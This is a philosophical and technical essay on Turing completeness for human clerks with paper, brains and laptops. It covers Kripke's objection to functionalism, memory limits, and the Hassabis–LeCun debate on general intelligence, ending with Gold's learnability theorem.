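At one step a second, a clerk would take about 546 days to run the five-state busy beaver without a break, or six and a half years working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The clerk would need little paper, because the 12,289 squares fit on nine of the 1,500-digit sheets that Turing imagined in 1950.

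An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and many calculations would take a clerk longer than that. Turing's note of instructions solves this problem because either the same person or someone else can continue from it. Forty-seven million people could each do one step of the busy beaver without needing to know what the calculation was for.

A very large stack of paper creates another difficulty, because its sheet numbers would be too long to recognise at a glance. Turing imagined a mathematical paper so long that it contained Theorem 157767733443477. A reader who came across that number again later could not tell at a glance that it was the same one, just as the clerk cannot tell two long rows of nines apart. A stack with that many sheets, each a tenth of a millimetre thick, would reach about 41 times the distance to the Moon.

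The clerk can do without page numbers by turning only to the next or previous sheet and marking the current square before taking a break. If the sheets get out of order, the clerk will need page numbers, and comparing two long numbers is itself a small calculation. Turing allowed for this in his argument, which still works if the clerk recognises some distant squares, provided that a Turing machine could also find them.

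### Mistakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanical method must produce its result "if carried out without error", so the definition excludes mistakes. Casares writes of an ideal mathematician who is "error free and eternal", whereas real clerks make mistakes and die. In about 1952 Turing played a game of chess by working through his program by hand, as he had no computer to run it. Each move took him around half an hour, and a later reconstruction of the program suggests that he did not always follow his own rules.

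A careful clerk who makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps would make about 4,700 over the whole run of the busy beaver, and a single one can ruin the result. If several clerks do each step separately and repeat it whenever their answers differ, a mistake gets through only if all of them make the same one. If each clerk errs with probability p, independently of the others, then k clerks let through at most about N × pᵏ mistakes in N steps.

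| Clerks | Chance of an unnoticed mistake in one step, at most | Expected unnoticed mistakes in 47,176,870 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,718 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00005 |

Two clerks would therefore probably get the right answer, and three almost certainly would. Each extra clerk allows a calculation 10,000 times as long with the same risk of error. No fixed number of clerks is enough for calculations of every length, but the number needed grows slowly, and 26 would be enough for 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

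These figures are optimistic because human mistakes are not independent. Clerks get tired at the same time of day, and a badly written 1 may look like a 7 to all of them.

In theory, even one unreliable clerk could be enough. In 2021 the computer scientists Ilir Çapuni and Peter Gács described a universal Turing machine that can complete calculations of any length even though each step has a small, fixed chance of going wrong. The machine stores its information redundantly and keeps repairing it, which requires a much longer rule table. The errors must be rare and independent, and the input must be suitably encoded. This does not conflict with Maass and Orponen's theorem that noise reduces a system to a finite-state machine, because their theorem covers only systems whose states lie in a bounded region, and a growing pile of paper is not bounded.

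### The person, the paper or the pair

Paper does nothing by itself, and a person without paper has limited memory, so only the pair can be strictly Turing complete. The person supplies the control, but a simple machine with six internal states, a reading head, a pen and a motor could also run the 24 rules. Hobbyists have built Turing machines out of Lego. If a person with external memory is Turing complete, so is a device of this kind.

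Not every device passes this test. The seven-state machine that divides by 7 would be no more powerful with endless paper, because its rules never make it write anything or go back. The control must be of the right kind, but it can be tiny.

A person can hear a new rule table explained and then follow it directly. The gadget needs the table written on its tape in its own code, and then works through it slowly. Both can compute the same functions, so this difference affects only speed and convenience.

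Casares believes that humans are the only Turing complete species, because only humans can learn any natural or artificial language. If he is right, other animals must lack something, such as the ability to treat arbitrary marks as instructions and keep obeying them. Having too few neurons cannot be the reason, because an ant has about 250,000, which gives it far more than six possible states.

Dresner holds that computing, in Turing's sense, is something a person does intentionally and visibly. If so, it is inexact to say that the *brain* does it. The brain needs eyes to read the paper and a hand to write on it, just as McCulloch and Pitts's net needed sensors and motor nerves to match a Turing machine. If a relay of clerks does the calculation, it is even harder to credit any single brain with it, since each clerk might do only one step.

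### Wells's External Tape Hypothesis

Wells (1994), in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, based a general theory of thinking on Turing's clerk. He proposed that the central nervous system, including the brain, is the control of a Turing machine, and that selected parts of a person's surroundings are its tape.

Most theories that compared the mind to a computer put the tape inside the head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, imagined a Turing machine whose sense organs print reports about the world on its tape. Researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks rejected this picture. Wells pointed out that a network is a finite-state machine once it has finished learning, so anyone who models the brain as a network and also thinks people have the power of a Turing machine must find a tape outside the network. He thought the surroundings were the natural place, since they already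 contain much stable structure that people can use directly.

One of his examples is a pedestrian who has to go straight on to the first traffic lights and then turn left. The pedestrian keeps going past side streets and roundabouts and changes course only at the lights. A Turing machine does much the same when it moves along its tape until it finds a particular symbol. Neither can reach a distant place without covering the ground in between.

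Wells also thought that psychologists had neglected the memory in a machine's control. For example, the Turing machine that checks brackets by crossing them off searches left for an opening bracket only after it has found a closing one. Its search state is therefore a memory of the closing bracket, although the state contains no copy of that bracket. Wells suggested that a person's internal states could work like this too, without containing a symbolic description of the world.

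He listed objections to his hypothesis, the last three of which came from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks:

| Objection | Wells's reply |
|---|---|
| A control only reacts to what it reads, which leaves no room for planning. | The brain has so many states that its reactions can depend on events long past. People may also learn to run through sequences of states without the objects that first caused them. |
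| Symbols on a tape stay the same until the control changes them, but objects in the world do not. | Theories that put the tape in the brain have similar difficulties. |
| A tape has a finite set of symbols, but countless things could stand for "3", even a vapour trail in the sky. | People may build up such signs from a small basic set, as a universal machine does with another machine's symbols. |
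| Many quantities in the world vary continuously. | People perceive some continuous stimuli as belonging to separate categories. |
| A tape can run backwards, but the world cannot. | A machine that undoes its own steps still moves forwards in time. |
| A tape can be blank, but the world cannot. | Universal machines also need something on their tape. |
| If the control contains the same symbols as the tape, the theory makes perception trivial. | A rule table only describes a control. A physical control need not contain any symbols. |

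The reply about planning is stronger than Wells realised, because he underestimated the number of states the brain can have. He estimated that ten billion neurons, each either on or off, have about 10³⁰ possible states. The correct figure is 2 to the power of ten billion, a number with about three billion digits. His other suggestion about planning weakens the hypothesis, as he acknowledged, because it allows some symbols inside the head.

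The reply about changing objects shows only that rival theories do no better. Ink stays where the clerk puts it, so the objection does little to weaken the argument about pencil and paper, but it is more serious for the rest of the world. The pedestrian reads the traffic lights but cannot use them to store intermediate results, and a finite-state machine could find its way to the lights just as well. Surroundings extend what a person can compute only if the person can write on them and read the result later.

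The psychologist Susan Blackmore reviewed a later book by Wells in Times Higher Education (*Conjure a sheep out of thin air*, 2006). She welcomed his approach but complained that he hardly mentioned similar theories, such as that of the philosopher Andy Clark. She also noticed an apparent contradiction. Wells wrote that Turing's machines never erase a 0 or 1 after printing it, and then quoted Turing's remark that a machine sometimes erases the symbol it is reading. The two statements are compatible because Turing's machines print their results on every other square and leave them there, while the squares in between hold rough notes that can be erased.

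### Gödel's objection

The argument about the person with paper treats the control as finite and unchanging, but a clerk who calculates for years will presumably learn something. Turing assumed finitely many states of mind because the clerk would confuse states that were too alike. Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, points out that this does not rule out a mind with infinitely many states, since Turing supposed only that a finite number "need be taken into account" in a calculation. Turing added that the restriction makes little difference, because a clerk can write more symbols on the paper instead of using more complicated states of mind.

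Shannon showed in 1956 that a machine with two states can do the work of any machine with n states and m symbols if it has 4mn + m symbols. The adding machine has two working states and three symbols, counting the blank, so Shannon's two-state version needs 27 symbols.

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that Turing had made a "philosophical error". In a 1972 note he wrote that the mind, in use, is "not static, but constantly developing", because people come to understand abstract terms more precisely and keep adding new ones. He thought the number of distinguishable states of mind might be finite at every stage and still grow towards infinity. His example was set theory, where mathematicians propose stronger and stronger axioms asserting that ever larger infinite collections exist. Gödel thought that a systematic way of finding such axioms might yield a function that no Turing machine can compute,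 but he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to make it a definite procedure.

The logician Hao Wang, who discussed these questions with Gödel, replied that a growing number of states is not enough to escape Turing's conclusion. If a control gained one new state every day according to a computable rule, a universal machine could imitate it by adding the new lines to the description on its tape each day. To escape the conclusion, the mind would have to develop in a way that no computable rule can reproduce.

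Kleene called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky" because an algorithm must be a finite set of instructions that one person can give another before the work begins. Chen thinks this misses the point because Gödel accepted Turing's account of algorithms and was asking whether people also have other kinds of effective methods.

Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, argues that Gödel misread Turing's 1936 paper. Turing treated the mind as static only while it calculates by rule, and following rules should not deepen the clerk's understanding. He was not trying to show that the mind can do nothing beyond mechanical procedures. This reading fits the 1948 report, in which Turing made "strict discipline" a condition of being a universal machine. He wrote there that intelligence also needs initiative, which he hoped to find out how to copy in machines.

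If Gödel were right that people can do things no Turing machine can, a person with endless paper would still be Turing complete, but not Turing equivalent. He told Wang that Turing's argument would show that people can do no more than a Turing machine if one also assumed that there is no mind separate from matter and that the brain works basically like a digital computer. Gödel thought the second assumption very likely but rejected the first. He suggested that scientists might disprove the first by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to do everything the mind observably does, but nobody has found such a shortage.

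## When the limits may be ignored

A person with endless paper gets the missing memory from outside. People who call a laptop or a brain Turing complete "in practice" often mean something else, namely that the system's own limits are beside the point. Calling a laptop Turing complete up to memory limits is a claim about what it would do with more memory and time, and nobody can test it by actually giving a laptop endless storage. The case for it has three premises:

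1. One can describe what a system is able to do without mentioning how soon it runs out of resources.
2. With more memory, the same organisation would handle longer problems.
3. The description of the system as a finite-state machine is true but explains very little.

### Competence and performance

Separating an ability from the limits on its use is most familiar from linguistics. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1965 that linguistic theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener unaffected by "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors" (quoted in Kowalenko 2009, *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*). He called a speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and the actual use of it *performance*. A reader who loses track of "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" may know every rule needed to understand it,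 and on Chomsky's view the failure is one of performance.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave evidence for treating failures this way. People often do better with such sentences if they have more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. None of these teaches them any grammar, which suggests that they already had the knowledge but lacked the resources to use it. Similarly, most people cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it on paper with the method they already know.

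Fodor and Pylyshyn also had a methodological reason for ignoring the limits. A theory of multiplication that had to cover only the problems people actually solve could store all the answers. A table for every pair of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries. The school method needs a table of the 100 products of single digits and a few rules about columns and carrying, and it works for five-digit numbers too. Ignoring the limits forces a theorist to look for the method and to account for memory separately.

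Minsky made a related point about machines in his 1967 book. A computer with a million two-state parts has 2 to the power of a million possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Minsky suspected that arguments based mainly on such a machine being finite aren't very significant. A complete table of a laptop's states would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the laptop has a processor and memory. Plugging in another drive would require an entirely new table, although the programs would run as before.

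These are good reasons for preferring one description to another, but they do not prove that the system would handle longer problems, because a convenient description can be wrong about cases that never arise. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that no argument can settle in advance whether to ignore the limits, and proposed judging the practice by whether it leads to successful science. The philosopher Saul Kripke doubted that a finite machine's physical make-up determines what it would do without its limits.

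### Kripke's objection

Kripke argued against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, much as a step in a program is, whatever material carries it out. He put part of the argument in a footnote to his 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and developed it in lectures two years later. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from the transcript of one lecture. Kripke asked what makes it true that a person working out 13 times 14 in their head is multiplying.

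One answer is that the brain runs a program that can multiply any two numbers. But Kripke pointed out that a realistic comparison would be between the brain and a finite-state machine, which can add numbers of any length but cannot multiply them. To add two binary numbers, the machine reads them from the right, one pair of digits at a time, and writes one digit of the answer at each step. It needs only two states, one for "nothing to carry" and one for "carry 1".

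To see why multiplication is different, suppose a machine with k states has to multiply 2ⁿ by itself. In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by n zeros, and the answer is a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After the machine has read the two 1s, it reads only zeros but still has to write n − 1 zeros and then a single 1. A machine with k states that keeps reading the same input starts repeating itself within k steps, so if n is greater than k, it will either never write the 1 or write it repeatedly. A machine with 100 states fails on 2¹⁰¹ times 2¹⁰¹ and may fail on smaller powers of 2.

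Kripke argued that if the brain is an imperfect version of a Turing machine that can multiply, it is also an imperfect version of many other machines. For example, Burgess defines *nultiplication* as the function that gives the product of two numbers when both are less than N, and 0 otherwise, where N is a power of ten larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever multiply numbers that large, so every answer a person gives fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

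Kripke argues that it is circular to say the person would give the product if nothing went wrong, because whether something has gone wrong depends on which function the person or machine is supposed to compute. If a calculator shows 0 for a very large input, it has malfunctioned as a multiplier but is working correctly as a nultiplier. The manufacturer's intentions can settle which one the calculator is, but an identical object that fell from the sky would have no manufacturer, and no human designed the brain.

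Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, states the general problem that it seems impossible to maintain, without circularity, that a physical system realises any particular function with an infinite domain (one defined for infinitely many inputs). He thought a very minor addition to the standard account of computing would solve it. Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, treats the argument as a refutation of functionalism. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), he extends it to ordinary computers and concludes that we may never know what computers are unless somebody solves the problem.

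Kripke's objection differs from a better-known one by Hilary Putnam, who argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state machine. Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that implementing a particular machine places strong demands on a system's organisation, which a rock does not meet. Kripke could accept this and still ask which function a machine with the right organisation would compute on inputs it can never handle.

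### Fodor's reply

Kripke made fun of the idea that a person would add enormous numbers correctly if only their brain were "stuffed with sufficient extra matter", and thought such speculation belonged in science fiction. In 1990 Fodor replied that scientists make equally strange assumptions all the time. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, assumes that molecules do not attract one another. Physicists accept it even though nobody knows what a universe without electrical forces would be like. As Kowalenko reports, Fodor defended the law that if we had unbounded memory, then, other things being equal, we could work out m + n for any two numbers m and n.

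The philosopher Martin Kusch objected in 2005 that the two laws are not alike. The gas law is part of a wider theory, and real gases follow it approximately. Physicists can also add what the law leaves out, such as the attraction between molecules, and get better predictions. Kusch found none of this in Fodor's law about memory.

Kowalenko answers that these requirements are too strict. A new law may come before the theory it belongs to, and putting back the missing factors does not always bring a prediction steadily closer to the truth. In an example Kowalenko borrows, a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first 99 are equally strong and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. Adding them one by one gives a total that jumps between two values and becomes correct only with the last force.

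Kowalenko also uses data on mental arithmetic. In one study, young adults made mistakes in about 1 per cent of single-digit additions. In another, the error rate was 18 per cent for small problems of the form x + y − z and 28 per cent when the numbers had two digits. Kowalenko thinks these people were trying to add and subtract but made mistakes because of their limited working memory, the short-term store that holds information during a task. Kowalenko finds this far more plausible than the idea that they were correctly computing some other, more complicated function.

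Fodor was right that a law about unbounded memory doesn't need a complete description of a world in which people have it. But the comparison with gases is not enough by itself to support such a law. Physicists know what each molecule would do without the attraction between molecules because they have a separate account of how molecules move. A claim about unbounded memory needs a similar account of how the system uses the memory it has.

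Such an account exists for a machine whose workings are known. A calculator that multiplies by the school method looks up the product of two digits, adds the carry and moves on to the next column. None of these steps depends on how many columns there are. A nultiplying calculator needs an extra part that detects when a number is too long. If N is 10¹⁰⁰, this part has to respond to a 101st digit. An engineer who took both calculators apart could find this part in only one of them, even if nobody ever entered a number that long.

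Real machines contain parts of this kind, such as the 64-bit addresses that limit how much storage a laptop can use. The laptop is therefore Turing complete up to memory limits if the added storage is a row of drives that it steps through one by one, but not if it is a larger store with addresses of the same length. The claim is therefore incomplete without a description of the added memory and how the system reaches it.

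Malfunctions are harder to deal with than missing memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. This person may be adding badly, or correctly computing a different function that involves no carrying. In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren suggested looking at what people nearly always answer in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. One objection in the entry is that someone who always answers with the sum in those conditions might still mean another function and be computing it incorrectly.

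That is a serious problem for a theory of what people mean by "plus". It matters much less for Turing completeness, which depends on what a system would do, not what it should do. A part that always fails is still one of the machine's parts, and the machine with that part either could simulate every Turing machine or could not. Occasional random errors do have to be left out, but we can identify them without mentioning multiplication, by counting only what each component does in the great majority of cases. The resulting claim depends on this choice, just as every claim of Turing completeness depends on the choice of an encoder and a decoder.

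The philosopher David Lewis offered a more ambitious reply, that some properties are objectively more natural than others and so are more likely to be what people mean. Addition follows the same rule however big the numbers get, while a function that changes its rule at N is, in his phrase, "worse by a disjunction". The encyclopedia reports the objection that it is unclear what would make one mathematical function more natural than another. Burgess can answer Lewis only with an "incredulous stare". The engineer with the two calculators does not need Lewis's theory, because the calculators have different circuits.

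### Adding memory to a brain

Nobody can take a brain apart and see what method it uses in this way. The phrase "more memory and nothing else changed" may also have no definite meaning for a brain.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn compared the ability to add with the fragility of a glass. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if somebody strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, he argued, a person can be disposed to give the right answer to sums that are too long to finish. The philosopher Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person who could handle every number might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, the person could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't show that they have the potential to beat him now.

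Boghossian's test gives different results for different kinds of added memory. A laptop with another drive resembles the glass because it has the same processor running the same instructions. So does a clerk with more paper, because nothing inside the clerk's head has to change. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence about pencil and paper therefore supports the claim that people are Turing complete with external memory better than it supports any claim about the brain alone. It shows that people have rules that can use extra storage on a page, but not what they would do with extra storage inside the skull.

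Adding storage inside the skull is a problem because the brain seems to keep much of its long-term memory in the strengths of its synapses, which also do the processing. Suppose a neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are active. With inputs A and B, it fires only if both are active. If someone connects a third neuron, C, to store one more bit, the first neuron still needs both A and B when C is off, but needs only one of them when C is on. The extra memory has therefore changed what the neuron computes, from "A and B" to "A or B". Adding a drive to a laptop doesn't interfere with its processor in this way, because the processor receives the drive's contents only when a program reads them.

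Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks by their nature cannot have expandable memory. They also believed that human thought has no fixed limit in principle, so they inferred that the mind cannot be a network. But their claim about memory, which Hadley adopted, does not hold for every network. Logic gates are simple networks, and engineers build laptops out of them, with the memory separate from the processor. How the brain is wired is therefore a question for experiments.

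The best evidence that memory and processing are separate in the brain concerns working memory. Kowalenko cites a standard model with four components: a central controller, a store for sounds, a store for visual and spatial information, and a buffer that combines information into episodes. People take considerably longer to do a main task while doing certain other tasks, which suggests that the tasks compete for a shared resource. A second task uses some of this resource without rewiring the brain. If people still add by the same method, only more slowly, then the method does not depend on a particular amount of memory.

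Kowalenko also relies on a 2005 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which older children and teenagers did mental arithmetic faster than younger ones but no more accurately. He infers that their working memory had become more efficient while their understanding of arithmetic had stayed the same, and compares limited memory to a speed limiter on a powerful car. The study is weak support for this comparison. It also found that a region at the side of the brain became more specialised for arithmetic with age, so the children's processing had changed as well. Nor does their performance on small sums show what would happen with unlimited memory, since other limits might remain.

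Separate memory is not strictly necessary, however. In Rule 110, the cellular automaton described earlier, every cell both stores a bit and takes part in the computation. Adding cells to the end of the row is still well defined, because every new cell follows the same eight-entry table and affects only its neighbours. Akhlaghpour mentions a 2010 model by Oku and Aihara that runs Rule 110 on a neural network of repeated units. A pattern of activity can spread into new units without changing the rule.

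Akhlaghpour distinguishes between a network that grows new units and one that draws on a reserve of idle units. In both cases, the units have to work the same way wherever they are, so that a computation doesn't depend on which ones it uses. The model by He and Wu, in which a trained control worked with larger rings without retraining, satisfies a condition of this kind. An ordinary network with random connections does not, because a new neuron's effect depends on where it connects.

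So adding only memory to a brain can make sense, but only if the brain stores things in a particular way. If it has a working store that the rest of the brain reads through a fixed channel, one can imagine a larger store with the same channel. If it instead keeps each memory in the connections that use it, what a larger brain would do depends on how someone connects the new neurons and what the brain then learns. The evidence on working memory makes the first account reasonable for small amounts of temporary information, but nobody has shown that it holds for a store large enough to serve as a tape.

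Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, explains that the theory of computation cannot decide between these accounts because it has no criteria for which physical objects compute. Similarly, number theory can determine whether a number is prime, but someone has to decide what counts as one cloud before anybody can ask whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. Designers make such decisions for laptops. For brains, Maley proposes testing whether they contain representations, and mechanisms that respond only to the physical properties that do the representing. He thinks that brains pass, but probably as analogue computers. That would not make them Turing complete up to memory limits, since an analogue computer need not have any memory that could grow.

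### Keeping the limits

Some psychologists thought it was a mistake to set the limits aside at all. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural network models, noted that few people can follow sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". They saw no need to assume a mechanism that could handle such sentences perfectly but fails for some other reason. Van der Velde's case for finite models, described earlier, is similar.

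Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory of unlimited competence also predicts difficulty with nested sentences, because each unfinished clause takes up some of the reader's limited memory. Such a theory explains the limits by a separate cause, and this can be tested. If memory is the cause, reducing the load on it should help with nested sentences, mental arithmetic and reversing digits alike, and doing a second task at the same time should make all three harder. If each skill had its own fixed limit, unaffected by time or paper, there would be little reason to believe in an unlimited ability behind it. The known effects of time and paper favour Fodor and Pylyshyn.

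Van der Velde's advice to keep people's limits in the model is sound for predicting what a person will do, because a model that reverses a million digits is a bad model of someone who can manage five. But a model with those limits built in cannot show whether the brain is Turing complete up to memory limits, even if its predictions are always right. A look-up table, a network trained on short strings and a universal machine with five squares of spare tape could all reverse five digits and fail at six. They would differ only in what they did with more memory, and for the look-up table and the network, one would first have to define what "more memory" means.

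## "Practically Turing complete" in the debate on general intelligence

People who call the brain Turing complete in conversation seldom say what they would add to it. In an interview that the blogger niplav (2024) quotes, the physicist David Deutsch calls our brains "Turing-complete bits of hardware". He holds that people have only two hardware limits, speed and memory capacity, and that technology can extend both.

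In the same essay, niplav objects that a person's memory is finite, and notes that many defenders respond by pointing to a person with pen and paper. Niplav accepts that such a person could carry out any algorithm but doubts that this makes people special, because a tulip in exactly the right surroundings could also carry out any program, by growing in the right directions and knocking over the right things. Someone would have to arrange the tulip's surroundings, just as someone has to put the person in a room with endless paper.

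The person's surroundings contribute much less than the tulip's. The clerk's paper is blank except for the program and the input, and the same room serves for every calculation. If the gardener has to rearrange the garden for each new calculation, the gardener is doing the computing, like the encoder that worked out a Turing machine's whole run in advance. If one fixed garden worked for every program, the tulip would be only a small part of a universal machine, like a single logic gate, while the clerk supplies all of the control. The essay ends by suggesting that people have a weaker kind of generality that other physical systems lack, or have less of, though its author knows of no exact definition.

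### Describing an algorithm and following it

The artificial intelligence (AI) researchers Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) argue in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* that people are Turing complete "in practical terms" because they can describe Turing complete systems. They do not mind whether a person's unaided thinking is strictly Turing complete, as long as people's reasoning is Turing complete at least with supports such as pencil and paper.

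Being able to describe a system does not imply being able to do what it does. Mathematicians can describe the Zeno machine, which finishes infinitely many operations in one second, but nobody infers that they can do the same. The argument from description works only because a person who understands a description of a Turing machine can usually carry out its steps. The argument about the clerk rests on the same premise, so what Mikolov and his co-authors call practical completeness amounts to being Turing complete with external memory.

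Mikolov and colleagues raised the matter because they were listing what a machine would need in order to learn as people do. One of their examples is repeating a sequence of symbols. No finite-state machine can do this for sequences of every length, but a look-up table can seem to. A table for all strings of 0s and 1s up to ten symbols long has 2,046 entries, and one for strings up to 30 symbols long has more than two billion. If the test strings also occur in the training data, the table gets a perfect score. A program that stores each symbol and then reads them all back is the same length whatever the string. They therefore want a machine that can represent any algorithm in a fixed length, so that it can learn the method from a few examples.

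They did not want to build a literal Turing machine, because other Turing complete designs are far more efficient. A random access machine, for example, can go straight to any place in its memory instead of moving along a tape square by square. Their guess was a system of simple units that work in parallel and grow in number as the task requires. They preferred growth to one enormous fixed store because each new unit could connect to the unit that produced it. They conjectured that the resulting structure would help the machine learn.

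### Hassabis and LeCun

The subject reached a much larger audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The technology news site The Decoder reported his remarks in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the speed and memory to search through enough moves.

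Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but wrote that the architecture of a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described the human brain and AI foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, as "approximate Turing Machines".

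"Approximate Turing machine" has no standard definition, and on a loose reading almost anything qualifies. For example, a list of answers for the numbers up to 999 agrees with a machine that adds 1, but only for those numbers. Hassabis's condition about time and memory makes his claim more substantial. He seems to mean that the brain is Turing complete up to memory limits, and that claim depends on whether the brain has a working store that could grow while everything else stayed the same.

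LeCun answered that a properly trained brain with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing complete, but horribly inefficient at the vast majority of computational problems. The two men therefore agreed about what a person could compute with unlimited pen and paper, but disagreed about whether a system should be called "general" for what it could do with unlimited resources or only for what it does well with the resources it has.

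In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors took a more skeptical position. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) calls it "far from an obvious fact" that human brains are even approximately Turing complete. This is consistent with LeCun's earlier concession, which concerned a person with paper and not a brain alone. The paper gives no reasons for the doubt, and argues that the question misses the point because people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

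They also deny that people could adapt to any computable task "given time and resources". Limits on memory, time and attention don't support that denial, because the condition removes them. Rejecting Hassabis's claim on his own terms requires a computable task that people could not learn however much time and memory they had.

Hassabis does not treat practical Turing completeness as sufficient for human-level intelligence. In January 2026, a month after he called foundation models approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

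### How many functions a brain can hold

LeCun also calculated the number of possible visual tasks. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. If each is either on or off, and a visual task consists of giving a yes or no answer to every possible pattern, there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks.

With three fibres there would be 2³ = 8 patterns. A task assigns yes or no to each of them, so there would be 2⁸ = 256 tasks. With a million fibres there are

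2^(2^1,000,000)

tasks. The exponent alone has 301,030 digits. LeCun then allowed the brain 10¹⁴ synapses and 32 bits for each, which makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits and therefore at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. Even if every setting performed a different task, the brain could perform only a vanishing fraction of them. He concluded that people are ridiculously specialised.

The arithmetic is right, and the generous figure of 32 bits per synapse doesn't change the result. But the same calculation applies to any store of fixed size. A store of B bits has 2^B settings, and n fibres allow 2^(2ⁿ) tasks, so there are more tasks than settings whenever 2ⁿ is greater than B.

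| Store | Capacity in bits | Number of fibres at which tasks outnumber settings |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop described earlier | 8.1 × 10¹² | 43 |
| Brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 52 |
| Bekenstein limit for a laptop | about 10⁴³ | 143 |
| Observable universe, on Lloyd's higher estimate | about 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

By this standard, the brain is less specialised than a laptop, and nothing that fits inside the observable universe is general. So the calculation cannot show that people are specialised in a way that a better-designed machine would not be.

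It also doesn't bear on Turing completeness. One universal Turing machine has six states and four symbols, so its table has 24 rules. Each rule either halts the machine or specifies one of 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 combinations of symbol, move and next state, so about 135 bits are enough to specify the table. There are at most about 2^135 tables of this size, far fewer than the settings of a brain. Yet this table, given the right program, can compute any computable function.

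The same is true of a person who reads instructions. Synapse settings limit how many tasks a person can perform without further instructions. A sheet of 1,500 digits holds about 5,000 bits, enough to distinguish 2^5,000 programs, and a second sheet adds another 5,000 bits. LeCun's calculation leaves out the tasks that a longer program could add.

It does show that few tasks have a pattern. A task such as "answer yes if an even number of fibres are on" has a very short program, however many fibres there are. Most of the 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks have no pattern, so a program for one of them is about as long as the complete table of answers. LeCun makes a similar observation in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He notes that any measure of complexity counts almost everything as random and only a tiny number of things as simple.

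Whether it matters that nobody can perform the random tasks depends on how much weight they should have. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a weighting in 2007, when they defined *universal intelligence* as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 110-bit program, and a patternless table of answers for a million fibres counts for almost nothing. LeCun's calculation gives every task the same weight, whereas on Legg and Hutter's measure an agent could fail nearly all of his tasks and still score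 well.

### Learning anything computable

Hassabis wrote that a general system can *learn* anything computable. This is a stronger claim than Turing completeness, because a Turing complete system can compute any computable function once somebody supplies the right program, while a learner has to find the program itself.

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied how far a learner can identify an unknown function f from its values. His learner receives f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, without end, and after each value it names a program as its current guess. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on one program that computes f. It does not have to detect that it has succeeded, and its time, memory and data are unlimited.

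Gold proved that no computable learner succeeds with every computable function. The proof builds, for any given learner, a function that defeats it:

1. Show the learner some values and note its guess.
2. Consider two ways of continuing, with 0s for ever or with 1s for ever. These are different functions, so the guess cannot be right for both. If the learner succeeds with both, at least one of them must eventually make it change its guess.
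3. Try longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until one of them makes the learner change its guess, and add that run to the values.
4. Repeat from the new guess.

If the learner could succeed with every computable function, the search in step 3 would always end. The steps would then produce a complete function, value by value, and a Turing machine could carry them out because the learner is computable. But the learner would change its guess about this function infinitely often, so it would never settle on one.

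This gives the sceptics a stronger argument than limited resources do. If "learning" means learning from examples and "anything computable" means every computable function, no single computable system has the ability Hassabis described, even with unlimited time, memory and data. A brain could have it only if it did something no Turing machine can do. For any one function, some learner succeeds because it guesses the function's program from the start, but picking that learner again means choosing the system after seeing the task.

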